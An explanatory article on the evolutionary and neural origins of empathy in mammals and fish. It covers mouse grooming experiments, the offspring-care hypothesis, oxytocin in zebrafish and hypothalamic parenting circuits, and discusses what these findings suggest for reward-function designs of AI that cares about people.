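# The origins of mammalian empathy as evidence for designing AI that cares

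## What is empathy, and why do AI researchers ask where it came from?

Empathy is a name for several ways one animal responds to another's feelings. Psychologists and neuroscientists study it in people, apes, dogs and rodents. Evolutionary biologists have long puzzled over the helping that sometimes goes with it, since the helper usually gives something up. Some AI researchers now read the same literature because they want machines that care what happens to people, and mammals are the clearest existing example of creatures that sometimes care about one another. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, has even called for AI with maternal instincts. How far biology can guide such a design depends on the kind of empathy and how it works in a living brain.

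Mice become anxious after half an hour in a narrow plastic tube. Lee, Lu and Zuo (2026), in *Adolescent Social Isolation Induces Persistent Impairments in Emotional Discrimination and Helping Behavior*, restrained mice this way, put each one into another mouse's home cage and filmed the pair for 15 minutes. The resident groomed the stressed visitor for longer than it had groomed an unstressed one the day before, though it sniffed both about equally. Stressed mice groom themselves a lot, but the residents were not simply copying them, since only 30 of the residents' 246 bouts of grooming began while the visitor was grooming itself. Strangers received as much grooming as cage-mates. Blumenthal, Kietzman and colleagues (2025), in *Stranger-directed consolation-like behavior in mice in a test of social decision making*, had found similar grooming of distressed strangers by accident. This surprised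 them because many researchers believed that rodents kept such behaviour for familiar partners.

The visitors seemed to benefit. Stressed mice that had spent 15 minutes with a companion explored an open arena much as unstressed mice did, while those that had waited alone kept to the edges, a usual sign of anxiety in rodents. This comparison does not show that the grooming helped, since company alone can calm a mouse. Every resident also met the unstressed visitor first, so the order of testing could have caused the increase in grooming. That is unlikely, because residents raised in isolation met the visitors in the same order and did not groom the stressed one more.

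Several different processes could produce the same grooming, and researchers have separate names for them.

| Term | Meaning | What it would be in the grooming mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional contagion | Taking on another's emotional state, with or without knowing where it came from | Becoming tense near a tense mouse |
| Affective empathy | Feeling something like what another feels because they feel it | Feeling tense because the visitor does, and registering that the tension is the visitor's |
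| Cognitive empathy | Working out what another feels, without necessarily sharing it | Recognising that the visitor is stressed |
| Empathic concern, or compassion | Being motivated to improve another's condition for their sake | Grooming so that the visitor will feel better |
| Personal distress | Self-focused discomfort at another's suffering, which can lead to escape instead of help | Grooming the visitor, or avoiding it, to end its own discomfort |
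| Prosocial behaviour | Behaviour that benefits another, whatever the motive | The grooming itself |

Researchers define empathy differently, so some disputes about animal empathy are partly about the word. The neuroscientist Tania Singer (2025), in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, sets four conditions for empathy: a person is in an emotional state, the state resembles someone else's, it arises from observing or imagining theirs, and the person knows this. The primatologist Frans de Waal (2008), in *Putting the Altruism Back into Altruism*, uses the word for any case in which one animal catches another's emotional state. A mouse could easily have empathy by de Waal's definition but not by Singer's.

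### How the kinds come apart

Lee and colleagues found one of these separations in mice. They housed adults alone for two weeks, then let each choose between two mice under wire cups, one of which had just come out of the restraint tube. The isolated mice spent more time beside the stressed mouse, as normally housed mice did, but when they met a stressed mouse face to face, they groomed it no more than a calm one. Two weeks of isolation straight after weaning removed both the preference and the extra grooming, and two months of later company did not restore either. Telling a stressed mouse from a calm one is cognitive empathy only in a thin sense, because an unusual smell might draw a mouse to the right cup without any grasp of what the other mouse feels.

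The separation is sharper in people. Singer's review describes psychopathy as an intact ability to reason about other minds with a weak tendency to share their feelings. Autistic people, by contrast, often have trouble inferring what others think, but they share feelings normally once researchers account for alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions that often accompanies autism. Among people in general, how strongly someone shares feelings does not predict how well they infer thoughts. Skill at reading others also does not imply goodwill. *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, by the social psychologist Daniel Batson (2009), gives the example of a chess player or negotiator who imagines an opponent's point of view to beat them.

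Feelings can also spread with very little understanding. When one newborn in a nursery cries, the others may start too. Rats and mice freeze when they see another animal receive electric shocks. Freezing is their usual response to danger they cannot escape. Keysers and Gazzola (2023), in *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents*, report that a recording of squeaks can be enough to make them freeze, even though the listener has no particular animal to feel for.

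An animal that catches another's distress may help, escape or do something that resembles neither. De Waal describes infant rhesus monkeys that respond to a screaming infant by embracing it, mounting it or piling on top of it, apparently to calm themselves. *Why help others?*, a review, describes an experiment in which rats could free a cage-mate from a restrainer, and some could also retreat to a dark room. Those with the dark room took longer to free the cage-mate. The others may therefore have helped partly to relieve their own distress, although rats like dark places anyway and the room may simply have distracted those that had it. The response also depends on which emotion the animal catches. According to the meta-analysis *Social contagion of pain and fear results in opposite social behaviors*, rodents that catch another's pain approach and groom it more, while those that catch its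 fear do so less.

Researchers disagree about whether concern can exist without shared feeling. Batson gives the example of an unconscious accident victim, who feels nothing but for whom a passer-by can still feel strong concern. De Waal treats emotional resonance as the core on which concern develops, and in an online reply to Batson he doubted that anyone would speak of empathy without an emotional connection. Batson's example shows that concern need not match what the other person feels at that moment. But the passer-by may draw on a remembered or imagined injury, so the example does not show that concern could arise in someone who had never shared a feeling.

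Prosocial behaviour requires none of these states. A honeybee that stings an intruder dies defending the hive, but de Waal suspects that its motive is closer to aggression than to kindness. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice* attributed mice's apparent rescue of trapped companions to interest in the restraining tube. An animal can also benefit from approaching a frightened neighbour, because the neighbour's smell carries information about danger. Keysers and Gazzola therefore consider it too early to credit rodents with empathic concern, although they treat emotional contagion in rodents as well established. The grooming mouse helps, and it can probably tell who needs help, but nobody yet knows whether it grooms for the other's sake.

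### Evolution and mechanism

Biologists explain why an animal helps others in two ways. An ultimate explanation covers why natural selection favoured the behaviour, while a proximate explanation covers what produces it in the living animal. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, uses the example of fever. The proximate explanation is how the body detects an infection and raises its temperature, and the ultimate explanation is how fever benefited the animals that had it. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen divided each kind of explanation in two, giving four topics to ask about: mechanism, development in the individual, evolutionary history and adaptive value. Lee and colleagues' isolation experiments bear on development, but they don't explain why mice that groom their neighbours should have had more surviving offspring.

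Explaining why a behaviour evolved does not explain the mechanism that produces it now. De Waal's example is sex, which evolved because it leads to offspring, although as far as anyone knows animals don't know this. He calls this motivational autonomy, meaning that once a behaviour has evolved, its motive can be independent of the benefit that made it evolve. So an animal can help without expecting a favour in return, even if its ancestors benefited from returned favours. Similarly, concern for strangers might have begun in parental care but now depend on different brain circuits from the ones that make a mother retrieve her pups.

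One mechanism can also fit more than one evolutionary history. Rats and mice catch each other's fear partly through the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the brain. On one account, this ability spread because parents who felt their young's distress looked after them better. Keysers and Gazzola favour another account, in which it spread because an animal that catches its neighbour's fear is ready for a predator before meeting it. They point out that a frightened observer will hide or flee if it can, which does nothing for the animal in trouble. Both accounts are consistent with the same neurons. Anyone designing a machine has to specify a mechanism, and evolutionary history helps with that mainly by suggesting where in the brain to look.

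### Regulating a body

Some theorists think emotions grew out of the processes that regulate the body and keep an animal alive. If they are right, sharing another's emotion may use those processes too. Homeostasis keeps internal variables such as temperature and energy within the range that allows survival, as when a cold animal shivers. Allostasis is regulation ahead of need. *Arts engagement, active inference, and allostatic regulation* describes how the brain uses the time of day, past experience and signs of threat to adjust hormones and heart rate in advance. Homeostasis and allostasis both depend on interoception, the nervous system's sensing of the body's interior, including signals about hunger, heartbeat and inflammation. In *An interoceptive model of energy allostasis linking metabolic and mental health*, Mehrhof, Fleming and Nord (2025) connect the three ideas by describing how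 the brain senses the body's energy reserves, predicts what it will need and changes behaviour accordingly.

Four parts of the brain come up repeatedly in this research.

- The hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain, regulates hormones, temperature and hunger, and contains cells that parental behaviour needs.
- The insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, receives signals from inside the body and helps turn them into conscious sensation and emotion.
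- The anterior cingulate cortex takes part in the unpleasantness of pain and, together with the insula, directs the hypothalamus and brainstem in adjusting the body.
- The dopamine reward system, which runs from the ventral tegmental area in the midbrain to the ventral striatum, supports motivation and learning from reward.

Reward has a more exact meaning in AI. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and training favours whatever behaviour brings the most reward over time, with distant rewards usually counting for less. The reward function is the rule that produces this number, which in a game might be the score. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) bases reward on a simulated body. The agent's drive, *D*, measures how far its internal state is from a set point, and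 its reward is β(*D* before − *D* after), where β is a positive constant. An agent whose drive falls from 9 to 1 when it eats receives 8β, and one that grows hungrier receives a negative reward. The formula does not include other agents, so any care for them must have another source.

### Two proposals for machines that care

The circuit-copying approach would give an AI the computations that innate brain circuits use to produce social motives. Its main advocate is Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, mainly the cortex and striatum, which begins life with almost everything to learn, and a Steering Subsystem in the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose logic the genes specify. The Steering Subsystem supplies the innate reactions and drives from which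 compassion, friendship and spite develop. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* presents the practical hope that working out how the brain's reward function leads people to compassion would give researchers a starting point for the reward function of an artificial general intelligence, a machine with human-level abilities across the board. Byrnes concedes that the present hypotheses rest largely on theorizing and need experimental data.

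For this to succeed, mammals would need innate circuits that produce concern for others, not only contagion or a wish to stop an unpleasant noise. Those circuits would have to work for adults and strangers as well as offspring. Their computations would also have to be simple enough to identify, and separable enough from the rest of the animal to run without a mammal's body. If people learn most of their compassion from how others treat them, copying the circuits would leave out much of what matters.

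The vulnerability approach starts from the agent's own needs. In 2019, Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed building machines that must regulate their own internal states to keep working. Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* describes these states as variables that represent the machine's "integrity" or "health". The proposal addresses a worry, also raised by Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, that a system that can read feelings but has nothing of its own at stake is like a human sociopath. For Yoshida and Man, vulnerability also requires that the agent become less able to repair its state as that state worsens, much as a starving animal becomes too weak to hunt.

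This approach works only if concern in mammals depends on the regulation of their own bodies, in which case an animal that senses its own internal state poorly would also tend to care less about others. Something must also connect one body's needs to another's, because even mammals that ignore or kill their neighbours regulate their own temperature and energy. Damasio recognises this difficulty and holds that an empathic AI would have to act as though harm to others were happening to itself. Yoshida and Man programmed such a connection, which they call homeostatic coupling, into simulated agents. The agents shared food reliably only when a partner's drive counted as part of their own; seeing the partner's hunger was not enough. If mammals have such a coupling from birth, it may well be an innate circuit of the kind Byrnes hopes to copy.

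## Did empathy evolve from the care of offspring?

A newborn rat cannot keep itself warm, find food or climb back into the nest, so it survives only if an adult attends to its needs. If mammals are born with anything that makes one animal respond to another's needs, the bond between parent and young is the obvious place to look for it. Several researchers argue that all mammalian empathy began as parental care and later extended to other adults. This hypothesis explains a good deal about why animals help each other, but it is less good at explaining why fear spreads from one animal to another, since this also happens in fish that never look after their young.

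Mammals and birds must feed, clean and warm their young, and the young signal their needs by crying or calling. De Waal reasons that parents who noticed these signals and reacted emotionally probably left more surviving offspring than indifferent ones. A parent could in principle respond to a cry without feeling anything, as a thermostat responds to cold, so in *Empathy in Primates and Other Mammals* (2011) de Waal adds that the signals agitate the parent as well as prompting it to act. *A neurobehavioral evolutionary perspective on the mechanisms underlying empathy* (Decety, Norman and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment that found something similar in hens. When the hens watched their chicks receive a mildly unpleasant stimulus, they became more alert, preened less and changed in eye temperature. They reacted differently when they received the stimulus themselves.

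Adults then came to respond to one another in the same way. As evidence, de Waal points out that mammals still make distress calls as adults, which suggests that calling still brings some benefit. Primates also lick and clean each other's wounds. Male macaques injured while trying to join a new group often return temporarily to their birth group, where they are more likely to get this treatment. But that group contains their relatives, who would have reason to help them even if helping between adults had not evolved from parental care.

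### Preston and Hrdy

The psychologist Stephanie Preston, who proposed the perception-action model of empathy with de Waal, made the hypothesis more specific in *The origins of altruism in offspring care* (2013). The paper is about altruistic responding, in which an animal perceives another's distress or need and feels an urge to help at some cost to itself. Preston models this on a rodent retrieving a pup that has fallen out of the nest. Preston expects the urge to be strongest when the one in trouble is as vulnerable as a newborn, visibly distressed and in need of immediate help. The observer must also know what to do and be able to do it.

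When those conditions fail, the observer may hold back. Female rats that have never given birth usually avoid pups at first, and begin to retrieve them only after several days with them. Preston takes this as a sign that approach and avoidance compete in the brain, and that the same competition decides whether a human bystander steps in. A strong swimmer may jump in after a drowning child while a weak swimmer stays on the bank, although both feel alarmed. The model can explain either outcome after the event, so to test it, researchers would have to measure the bystanders' competence beforehand.

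The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy instead asks why humans became so much more attentive to one another than other apes are. A chimpanzee mother carries her infant constantly and raises it almost alone. In *The emergence of emotionally modern humans* (2020), Hrdy and Burkart argue that our ancestors could not have raised their young this way, because the young matured slowly, needed a great deal of food and were born close together. They suspect that by about two million years ago mothers were relying on other group members to feed children, a system biologists call cooperative breeding. Perhaps 3% of mammal species practise it. Humans and two groups of small South American monkeys, marmosets and tamarins, are the only primates in which individuals other than the mother provide food for infants on a large scale. According to *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*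 (2017), people other than the mother provide about half of childcare after early infancy across present-day human cultures.

Shared childcare changed what infants had to do to survive. Human mothers became more selective than other apes about which newborns to raise, and mothers in some traditional societies abandon newborns when conditions are bad. On Hrdy's account, infants therefore had to win over their mothers and a wider circle of carers. Those best at reading adults' moods and intentions, and at appealing to them, were the most likely to live. Selection thus acted on infants as well as on the adults who responded to their cries. Even a newborn's fat, which makes up 10–14% of body weight in humans and 3–4% in chimpanzees, may be a signal of health.

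Hrdy's account explains interest in other minds better than concern for others, since an infant that studies adults to get fed is not yet helping them. The adults' care for the infant explains concern better, but helpers can have other motives, since in some cooperatively breeding species the group punishes members that do not help. Hrdy and Burkart call their reconstruction "inevitably speculative", as nobody can observe early human infants. Some of the attentiveness is also older than cooperative breeding. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* (Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues, 2025) reports that several other primates, and rats, keep track of a partner's task as well as their own.

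### How the predictions fare

If concern for others grew out of the care of offspring, species that share this care more widely should be more helpful in general. Burkart and colleagues report that, in both primates and birds, the more a species relies on carers other than the mother, the more readily its members help without being asked. Marmosets and tamarins, for instance, announce that they have found food and are ready to share it.

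Consolation does not follow the same pattern. Chimpanzee mothers get little help, yet chimpanzees often comfort the loser of a fight. De Waal and colleagues recorded hundreds of cases, in which bystanders made contact with victims more often than with aggressors, and more often after a serious attack than a mild one. Observers using the same method found no consolation in monkeys, whose mothers are also devoted. De Waal attributes the difference to the apes' greater ability to tell their own emotions from someone else's. The mice that groom stressed companions fit this explanation poorly, unless their grooming is something simpler that only resembles consolation.

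Comparisons between species are further weakened because researchers have mostly studied animals that care for their young. *Caring animals and care ethics* (2022) lists pigs, chimpanzees, geese, dogs, mice, rats, prairie voles and chickens, all mammals or birds, as species in which experiments have found emotional contagion. The list cannot show that contagion depends on parental care, because it includes no species that lacks parental care.

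In most mammals, females do most of the caring for offspring, so one might expect them to respond more strongly to distress. In one experiment that Decety and colleagues describe, female mice approached a familiar mouse of their own sex more often when it was in pain, but male mice did not. Male rivalry may explain this difference as much as maternal care does. Male mice became less sensitive to pain themselves when they watched an unfamiliar male in pain, and de Waal suggests that competition between them was the reason. A brain-imaging study, *Increased activation in the bilateral anterior insulae in response to others* (2021), found that the anterior insula responded more strongly to other people's pain in mothers than in women without children. Motherhood may cause the stronger response, or women who respond more strongly may be more likely to have children.

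Preston does not predict that women will always help more. Males and females without young can also learn to retrieve pups, and a rescuer's strength and skill matter. Men are the large majority of recipients of the Carnegie Medal, an American award for risking one's life to save someone. Because the offspring-care hypothesis is compatible with a sex difference in either direction, sex differences are weak evidence for it.

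The features that should attract help are easier to test. Hrdy and Burkart cite brain-imaging work showing that even women who have never had children find the faces of plump, healthy babies more rewarding to look at. This shows a sensitivity to infants, but the hypothesis needs adults in distress to set off the same response. *Altruism in the wild* (Hauser, Preston and Stansfield, 2014) tested something closer to that. Actors who looked happy, sad or neutral walked up to a door behind a stranger, and people held the door most often for the happy ones. When people chose between hypothetical hospital patients, they thought sad patients were sicker and gave them more help, but they still preferred happy patients if helping meant spending time together. Distress seems to draw help mainly when it signals serious need, as Preston's model requires, and in everyday life a wish for pleasant company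 can easily outweigh it.

The versions of the hypothesis make different predictions about who gets help. De Waal expects closeness to matter, because animals catch emotions more readily from those they have ties with. Several mouse experiments support this. Mice with a mild stomach ache writhed more when they could see another mouse writhing, but only if the two were cage-mates, and female mice froze more at the pain of a close relative than at that of a distant one. But Lee and colleagues and Blumenthal and colleagues saw mice groom distressed strangers. Preston's version explains this more easily, since it holds that need triggers the response. The experiments also measured different responses, and familiarity may affect how much of another's pain a mouse catches without determining whether it grooms.

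### From kin to strangers

In standard evolutionary theory, selection can favour costly help to a relative when *rB* > *C*, where *B* is the benefit to the recipient, *C* is the cost to the helper and *r* is how closely the two are related. For a parent and its offspring *r* is ½, and for an aunt and her niece it is ¼. On the face of it, this means selection would not favour costly help to a stranger, for whom *r* is close to zero.

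However, the rule applies to the average result of a habit, and an animal need not recognise its kin to follow a habit that benefits them. Suppose a mother retrieves every crying pup she finds, and nine in ten are her own. The average *r* is then 0.45, and selection favours the habit whenever the benefit is more than about 2.2 times the cost. If she could recognise her own pups perfectly, that figure would fall only to 2. If she ignored one of her own by mistake, she could also lose it, while retrieving another mother's pup takes only a short walk. Selection would therefore do little to make such mothers choosier. Decety and colleagues argue more generally that any motive that raises the fitness of kin will spread, even if it also extends to non-relatives.

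Biologists call it co-option when a trait that evolved for one purpose comes to serve another. The simplest rule that could extend care from pups to adults is the one de Waal calls preconcern: "If you feel another's pain, get over there and make contact." An animal can follow it without understanding what is wrong. De Waal proposed it partly because infant monkeys pile onto a screaming infant. They go to the source of the distress, though they could run to their mothers if they only wanted to calm themselves. An animal with this rule would not waste much effort on strangers, because it would feel less of their distress.

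Help for strangers may be just a by-product of such a rule. In a 1960s experiment that Preston discusses, mother rats pressed a bar that delivered pups down a chute, and they kept collecting hundreds of pups that were not their own. No wild rat would meet so many strange pups, so there has been no selection against this behavior. Decety and colleagues think the wider response became useful in itself, because animals that noticed distress in unrelated group members could communicate and bond with them. The mouse experiments give this some support, since male mice respond differently to cage-mates and to strange males, which suits life among adult rivals but has no obvious use in rearing pups. Both views could be right, either for different species or for different stages in the evolution of one species.

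### Fear among zebrafish

Zebrafish scatter their eggs and leave them. If fear spreads between zebrafish by the same mechanism as between mammals, that mechanism probably did not evolve for parental care.

Akinrinade, Kareklas and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionarily conserved role of oxytocin in social fear contagion in zebrafish*, tested this with an alarm substance that the fish release from damaged skin. They kept each test fish overnight in a small tank beside a tank of four unfamiliar fish. The next day they released either the alarm substance or distilled water into the neighbours' tank, which the test fish could see but did not share water with. To check that test fish could show fear themselves, they gave the alarm substance directly to others that had an empty tank beside them. Software measured how long each fish spent darting erratically or frozen in the five minutes before the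 release and the ten minutes after.

Normal fish took on the behaviour of their alarmed neighbours. Fish with a mutation that prevents them from making oxytocin did not, although they reacted when the alarm substance reached them directly. Oxytocin is a hormone best known in mammals for its part in birth, nursing and bonding.

For a second test, Akinrinade and colleagues placed each fish between two screens. One showed a fish swimming calmly for five minutes, and the other showed a fish that three times swam for a minute and then darted and froze for 40 seconds. Normal observers turned more sharply when the filmed fish darted and slowed down when it froze. The mutants did neither, but an injection of the fish form of oxytocin restored both responses. Both screens then showed calm swimming, and the observer could approach either. Normal fish, unlike the mutants, preferred the side where they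 had seen the frightened fish. The uninjected groups differed slightly in sex, with 25 males in the normal group and 18 males and 7 females in the mutant group. This is unlikely to explain the result, because the hormone also made the difference in the injected groups, which included both sexes.

Oxytocin also affects how fear spreads in mice. In *Oxytocin enhances observational fear in mice*, Pisansky, Hanson and colleagues (2017) found that oxytocin increased the fear that mice catch from one another and that blocking its receptor prevented it. Short-term changes in oxytocin had no effect on how mice learned fear for themselves. The brain areas involved in zebrafish also correspond to those in mammals. They include counterparts of the mammalian striatum and lateral septum, and they receive oxytocin fibres from the preoptic area, which in mammals contains the cells needed for parental behaviour.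 Zebrafish and mammals may have inherited this mechanism from their last common ancestor, which lived more than 400 million years ago, or the two lines may have evolved the same use for oxytocin separately. Akinrinade and colleagues favour inheritance.

Most bony fish do not care for their young, so the ancestors of zebrafish probably didn't either, although a defender of the offspring-care hypothesis could reply that some fish do guard their young and that these ancestors may have done so too. It is less clear what the zebrafish caught from each other. The biologist Hans Hofmann, whom the Associated Press (2023) interviewed about the study, compares oxytocin to a thermostat that sets how much social events matter to an animal. Fish without it may take less notice of others. A fish that copies darting and freezing need not feel afraid, although the preference for the formerly frightened fish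 shows that observers retained something about it after the movements had stopped.

That preference might also reflect concern. A Technology Networks report calls such approaches "other-oriented acts" and likens them to behaviour in mammals. But fish, like rodents, may approach a frightened neighbour for information about danger, and any fish is safer in company. The experiment also gave observers no way to relieve the other fish's distress. It therefore supports the view that contagion is older than parental care, and makes de Waal's estimate that empathy is about as old as mammals and birds too recent for contagion. Concern may well have evolved later, with parental care, but the evidence for this is mostly that nobody has demonstrated concern in a species without parental care, and few researchers have looked.

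### Rival explanations

Three other explanations account for some of the same behaviour without parental care.

| Explanation | What selection favoured | Whose distress should matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring care | Parents who respond to their young's distress | Anyone young, helpless or in urgent need |
| Group alarm | Animals that catch fear before they meet the danger | Any neighbour, related or not |
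| Kin selection without parenting | Animals that help siblings and other relatives | Relatives, the closer the better |
| Reciprocity | Animals that help partners who help them later | Familiar partners |

Group alarm, which Keysers and Gazzola favour as the explanation for rodents, also best explains the zebrafish findings. It fits flocks of birds too, which take off together when one bird is startled. According to *Emotions spread like contagious diseases* (2025), zebrafish given an anti-anxiety drug made untreated fish in the same tank less anxious. This also fits an alarm system, since a relaxed neighbour is a sign that the danger has passed. But alarm gives an animal no reason to groom a companion or open its cage. Rodents groom more after catching another's pain but not its fear, so care may explain why pain spreads, and alarm why fear does.

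Kin selection is harder to separate from the offspring-care hypothesis, because parental care is itself a case of kin selection. Animals might have evolved to help their siblings directly, rather than by extending parental care to them. Comparisons between mammals can hardly distinguish these explanations, because mammals that live among siblings also have mothers that nursed them. If the help animals gave depended closely on relatedness, that would favour the direct explanation. Grooming of strangers counts against it, though a mouse whose ancestors lived among relatives might treat any nearby mouse as a relative.

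Reciprocity can explain why help between unrelated adults lasts once it exists, but it less easily explains how such help starts. The first animal to help in a population of non-helpers gives something up and gets nothing back. An urge to help that parents already had would solve this problem, which is why de Waal treats kin selection and reciprocity as influences on whom animals help out of empathy, not as alternatives to its origin in parental care.

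De Waal and Preston trace empathy to parental care, and the philosopher Patricia Churchland traces morality to it as well. If help for adults is an extension of parental care, brain cells that an animal needs for looking after its young should also be involved when it helps another adult. The rival explanations do not imply this. UCLA Health reported such cells in mice in 2026.

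## Do the brain circuits for parenting also drive help for adults?

Mice use some of the same brain cells to look after pups and to groom stressed adults. When researchers silence cells that a mouse used with one, it grooms the other less. The cells lie in the medial preoptic area (MPOA), a region at the front of the hypothalamus. Neuroscientists have studied the MPOA's role in parenting since the 1970s, and their findings about pup care affect how much we can conclude from the overlap.

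### From a pup's cry to care

A mouse finds a pup by its ultrasonic calls and smell, then examines it by touch and by scents it can detect only on contact. Jamieson and Kohl (2026), in *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour*, report that a mother that loses one sense still responds to pups almost normally, while losing two or more badly impairs her care. They also describe fibres from the MPOA that respond to live pups and the smell of pups, but not to recorded pup calls or pup-like objects, so at least part of this circuit does not simply detect cries.

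When researchers damage the MPOA of a female rat, she stops retrieving pups, grooming them and building nests, though she still moves and perceives her surroundings more or less normally. Damage also disrupts care in mice, sheep and marmosets. Delivering the hormones oestradiol or prolactin to the MPOA can bring out maternal behaviour in virgin females and in males.

The laboratory of Catherine Dulac, a neuroscientist at Harvard, identified which of the area's cells matter for parenting. In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behavior*, Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) found that cells producing galanin, a small signalling molecule, become active when mice of either sex look after pups. A different group became active during mating. Destroying the galanin cells made the mice much worse parents. Activating them in virgin males, which usually attack pups, suppressed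 the attacks, according to the review *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice*.

The laboratory then traced where these cells send their signals, in *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour* (Kohl, Babayan and colleagues, 2018). It found that the galanin cells project to about 20 brain areas, but that cells projecting to one area mostly do not project to the others. The researchers made the cells sensitive to light, so that an implanted optical fibre could switch a single connection on in some mice and off in others. To measure how keen a mouse was to reach pups, they put a barrier in its cage and counted how often it climbed over.

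| Where the galanin cells project | Connection switched on | Connection switched off (virgin females) |
|---|---|---|
| Periaqueductal gray, a midbrain area that helps produce instinctive movements | More pup grooming in both sexes, fewer attacks by virgin males, no change in barrier crossing | Less pup grooming |
| Ventral tegmental area (VTA), the source of the dopamine reward system | More barrier crossing in both sexes, no change in how mice treated the pups | Less barrier crossing and less time in the nest |
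| Medial amygdala, which processes social smells | Less fighting between males, almost no change towards pups | No clear effect |

Each group had only about ten mice. But for the periaqueductal gray and the VTA, switching the connection off had the opposite effect to switching it on, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance.

The VTA experiment shows that wanting to reach a pup is separate from wanting to care for it. Virgin males climbed the barrier more often when the VTA reward connection was on, but they still attacked the pups afterward. Under the circuit-copying approach, an AI with a copy of this connection alone might be eager to approach people, but the copy would not determine how it treated them.

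The dopamine that the VTA sends to the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, seems to make pups rewarding. In the experiment Preston discusses, mother rats press a bar to get pups, and Jamieson and Kohl add that rats sometimes press more often for pups than for cocaine. In virgin female mice that are learning to retrieve pups, the VTA's dopamine cells are most active on contact with a pup, and become less active as the mouse improves. Inhibiting these cells at the moment of contact makes the mouse worse at retrieving pups later, so dopamine helps mice learn to care for pups.

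The galanin cells may not be the main link between the MPOA and this reward system. When Kohl and colleagues recorded from galanin cells that project to the VTA, they found no significant change in activity during parenting. Only four of the twelve mice showed even a weak response, which came as they entered the nest.

### Hormones and experience

Cells that respond to prolactin, the hormone that supports milk production, are a better candidate. *A prolactin-receptive neural circuit drives maternal interactions with pups in mice* (2026) describes a group of these cells that projects from the MPOA to the VTA and becomes active specifically when a mouse interacts with pups. Activating this connection released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and made virgin females interact with pups more. Inhibiting it blocked the dopamine release that pups normally cause. Females usually interact with pups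 more after giving birth, but did not when the researchers removed prolactin's action on these cells. These results need not contradict those of Kohl and colleagues, since some MPOA cells with prolactin receptors do not produce galanin.

Pregnancy changes the galanin cells as well. Jamieson and Kohl explain that oestradiol, the main form of oestrogen, makes these cells fire less at rest but respond more readily to input. Progesterone makes them form new connections. The cells then respond more strongly and more selectively to pups. When researchers deleted the receptor for either hormone from the galanin cells, pregnancy no longer made the mice more parental.

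Other cells in the hypothalamus can turn this system on without a pup. In *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting*, researchers activated a nearby group of cells in mothers that had no pups with them. Among cells with both galanin and the receptor for the hormone calcitonin, the share that were active rose from 7.7% to 48.1%. Hormones also affect parenting in fathers. In *A Neuro-hormonal Circuit for Paternal Behavior Controlled by a Hypothalamic Network Oscillation*, prolactin excited the galanin cells of male mice, and males whose MPOA cells lacked the prolactin receptor cared for pups less.

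But hormones are not essential. Virgin female rodents that spend time with pups can learn to care for them even after researchers remove their ovaries or pituitary gland. Young mice abruptly start caring for younger siblings between the 14th and 15th days of life, just as their galanin cells begin to respond to pups, and they need neither ovarian hormones nor earlier social experience to do so. Mice therefore seem to develop the basic circuit whether or not they become parents, and hormones and experience adjust how readily it produces care. A circuit that exists in non-parents could also serve purposes other than parenting.

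Primates have a similar group of cells. *A calcitonin receptor-expressing subregion of the medial preoptic area* found that individual marmoset carers differed consistently in their sensitivity to infants and their tolerance of them. MPOA cells with the calcitonin receptor became active during infant care, as they do in mice. After researchers destroyed this part of the MPOA, the marmosets tolerated and carried infants less, but their health and other social behaviour stayed normal.

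This makes it more likely that mammals in general use such cells for parenting. It doesn't support the idea that they also use these cells to help adults, because the damage left the animals' other social behaviour intact. But it is only weak evidence against that idea. Observers have not found consolation in monkeys, so these animals may rarely have comforted adults even before the damage.

### Care or attack

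Male mice may kill pups, but they become caring three weeks after mating, when their own pups might be born, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's Catherine Dulac and her team locate neurons tied to parental behavior* (2015). They stay protective until the pups reach weaning age about three weeks later, then become infanticidal again.

Virgin males have a working circuit for care, but they normally suppress it. Wu and colleagues found that virgin males with a genetic defect in the vomeronasal organ, a scent organ in the nose, looked after pups instead of attacking them. So the smell of a pup, which helps a mother find it, also helps provoke virgin males to attack.

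In female mice, the balance between caring for pups and killing them depends on two groups of cells that inhibit each other. In *Antagonistic circuits mediating infanticide and maternal care in female mice*, Mei, Yan and colleagues (2023) studied a group in the MPOA that promotes care and another in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis (BNST) that promotes infanticide. The BNST is closely connected to the amygdala and hypothalamus. According to NYU Langone's *Dayu Lin, PhD*, the BNST was highly active before motherhood and dampened the MPOA. After the mice gave birth, MPOA activity rose and probably suppressed the drive to attack. New mothers tended to spare both their own pups and those of other mothers. Preston had inferred a similar competition between approach and avoidance from rats' behaviour.

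Many other influences shift this balance. Xiao, Chen and colleagues, in *Concerted actions of distinct serotonin neurons orchestrate female pup care behavior*, found that serotonin cells projecting to the MPOA promote care in mothers, while others projecting to the BNST suppress contact with pups in virgins. Autry, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Urocortin-3 neurons in the mouse perifornical area promote infant-directed neglect and aggression*, identified cells that make mice neglect or attack pups. Cells involved in stress connect directly to these cells, so stress could suppress care through them. Hunger can also make a virgin female neglect or attack pups, because the cells that produce hunger inhibit the MPOA. However, hunger does not make her attack pups if she has had enough experience with them.

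The effect of a signal can depend on its strength. According to Jamieson and Kohl, weak stimulation of one group of cells in the medial amygdala made male mice groom pups, and stronger stimulation of the same cells could make the mice kill them.

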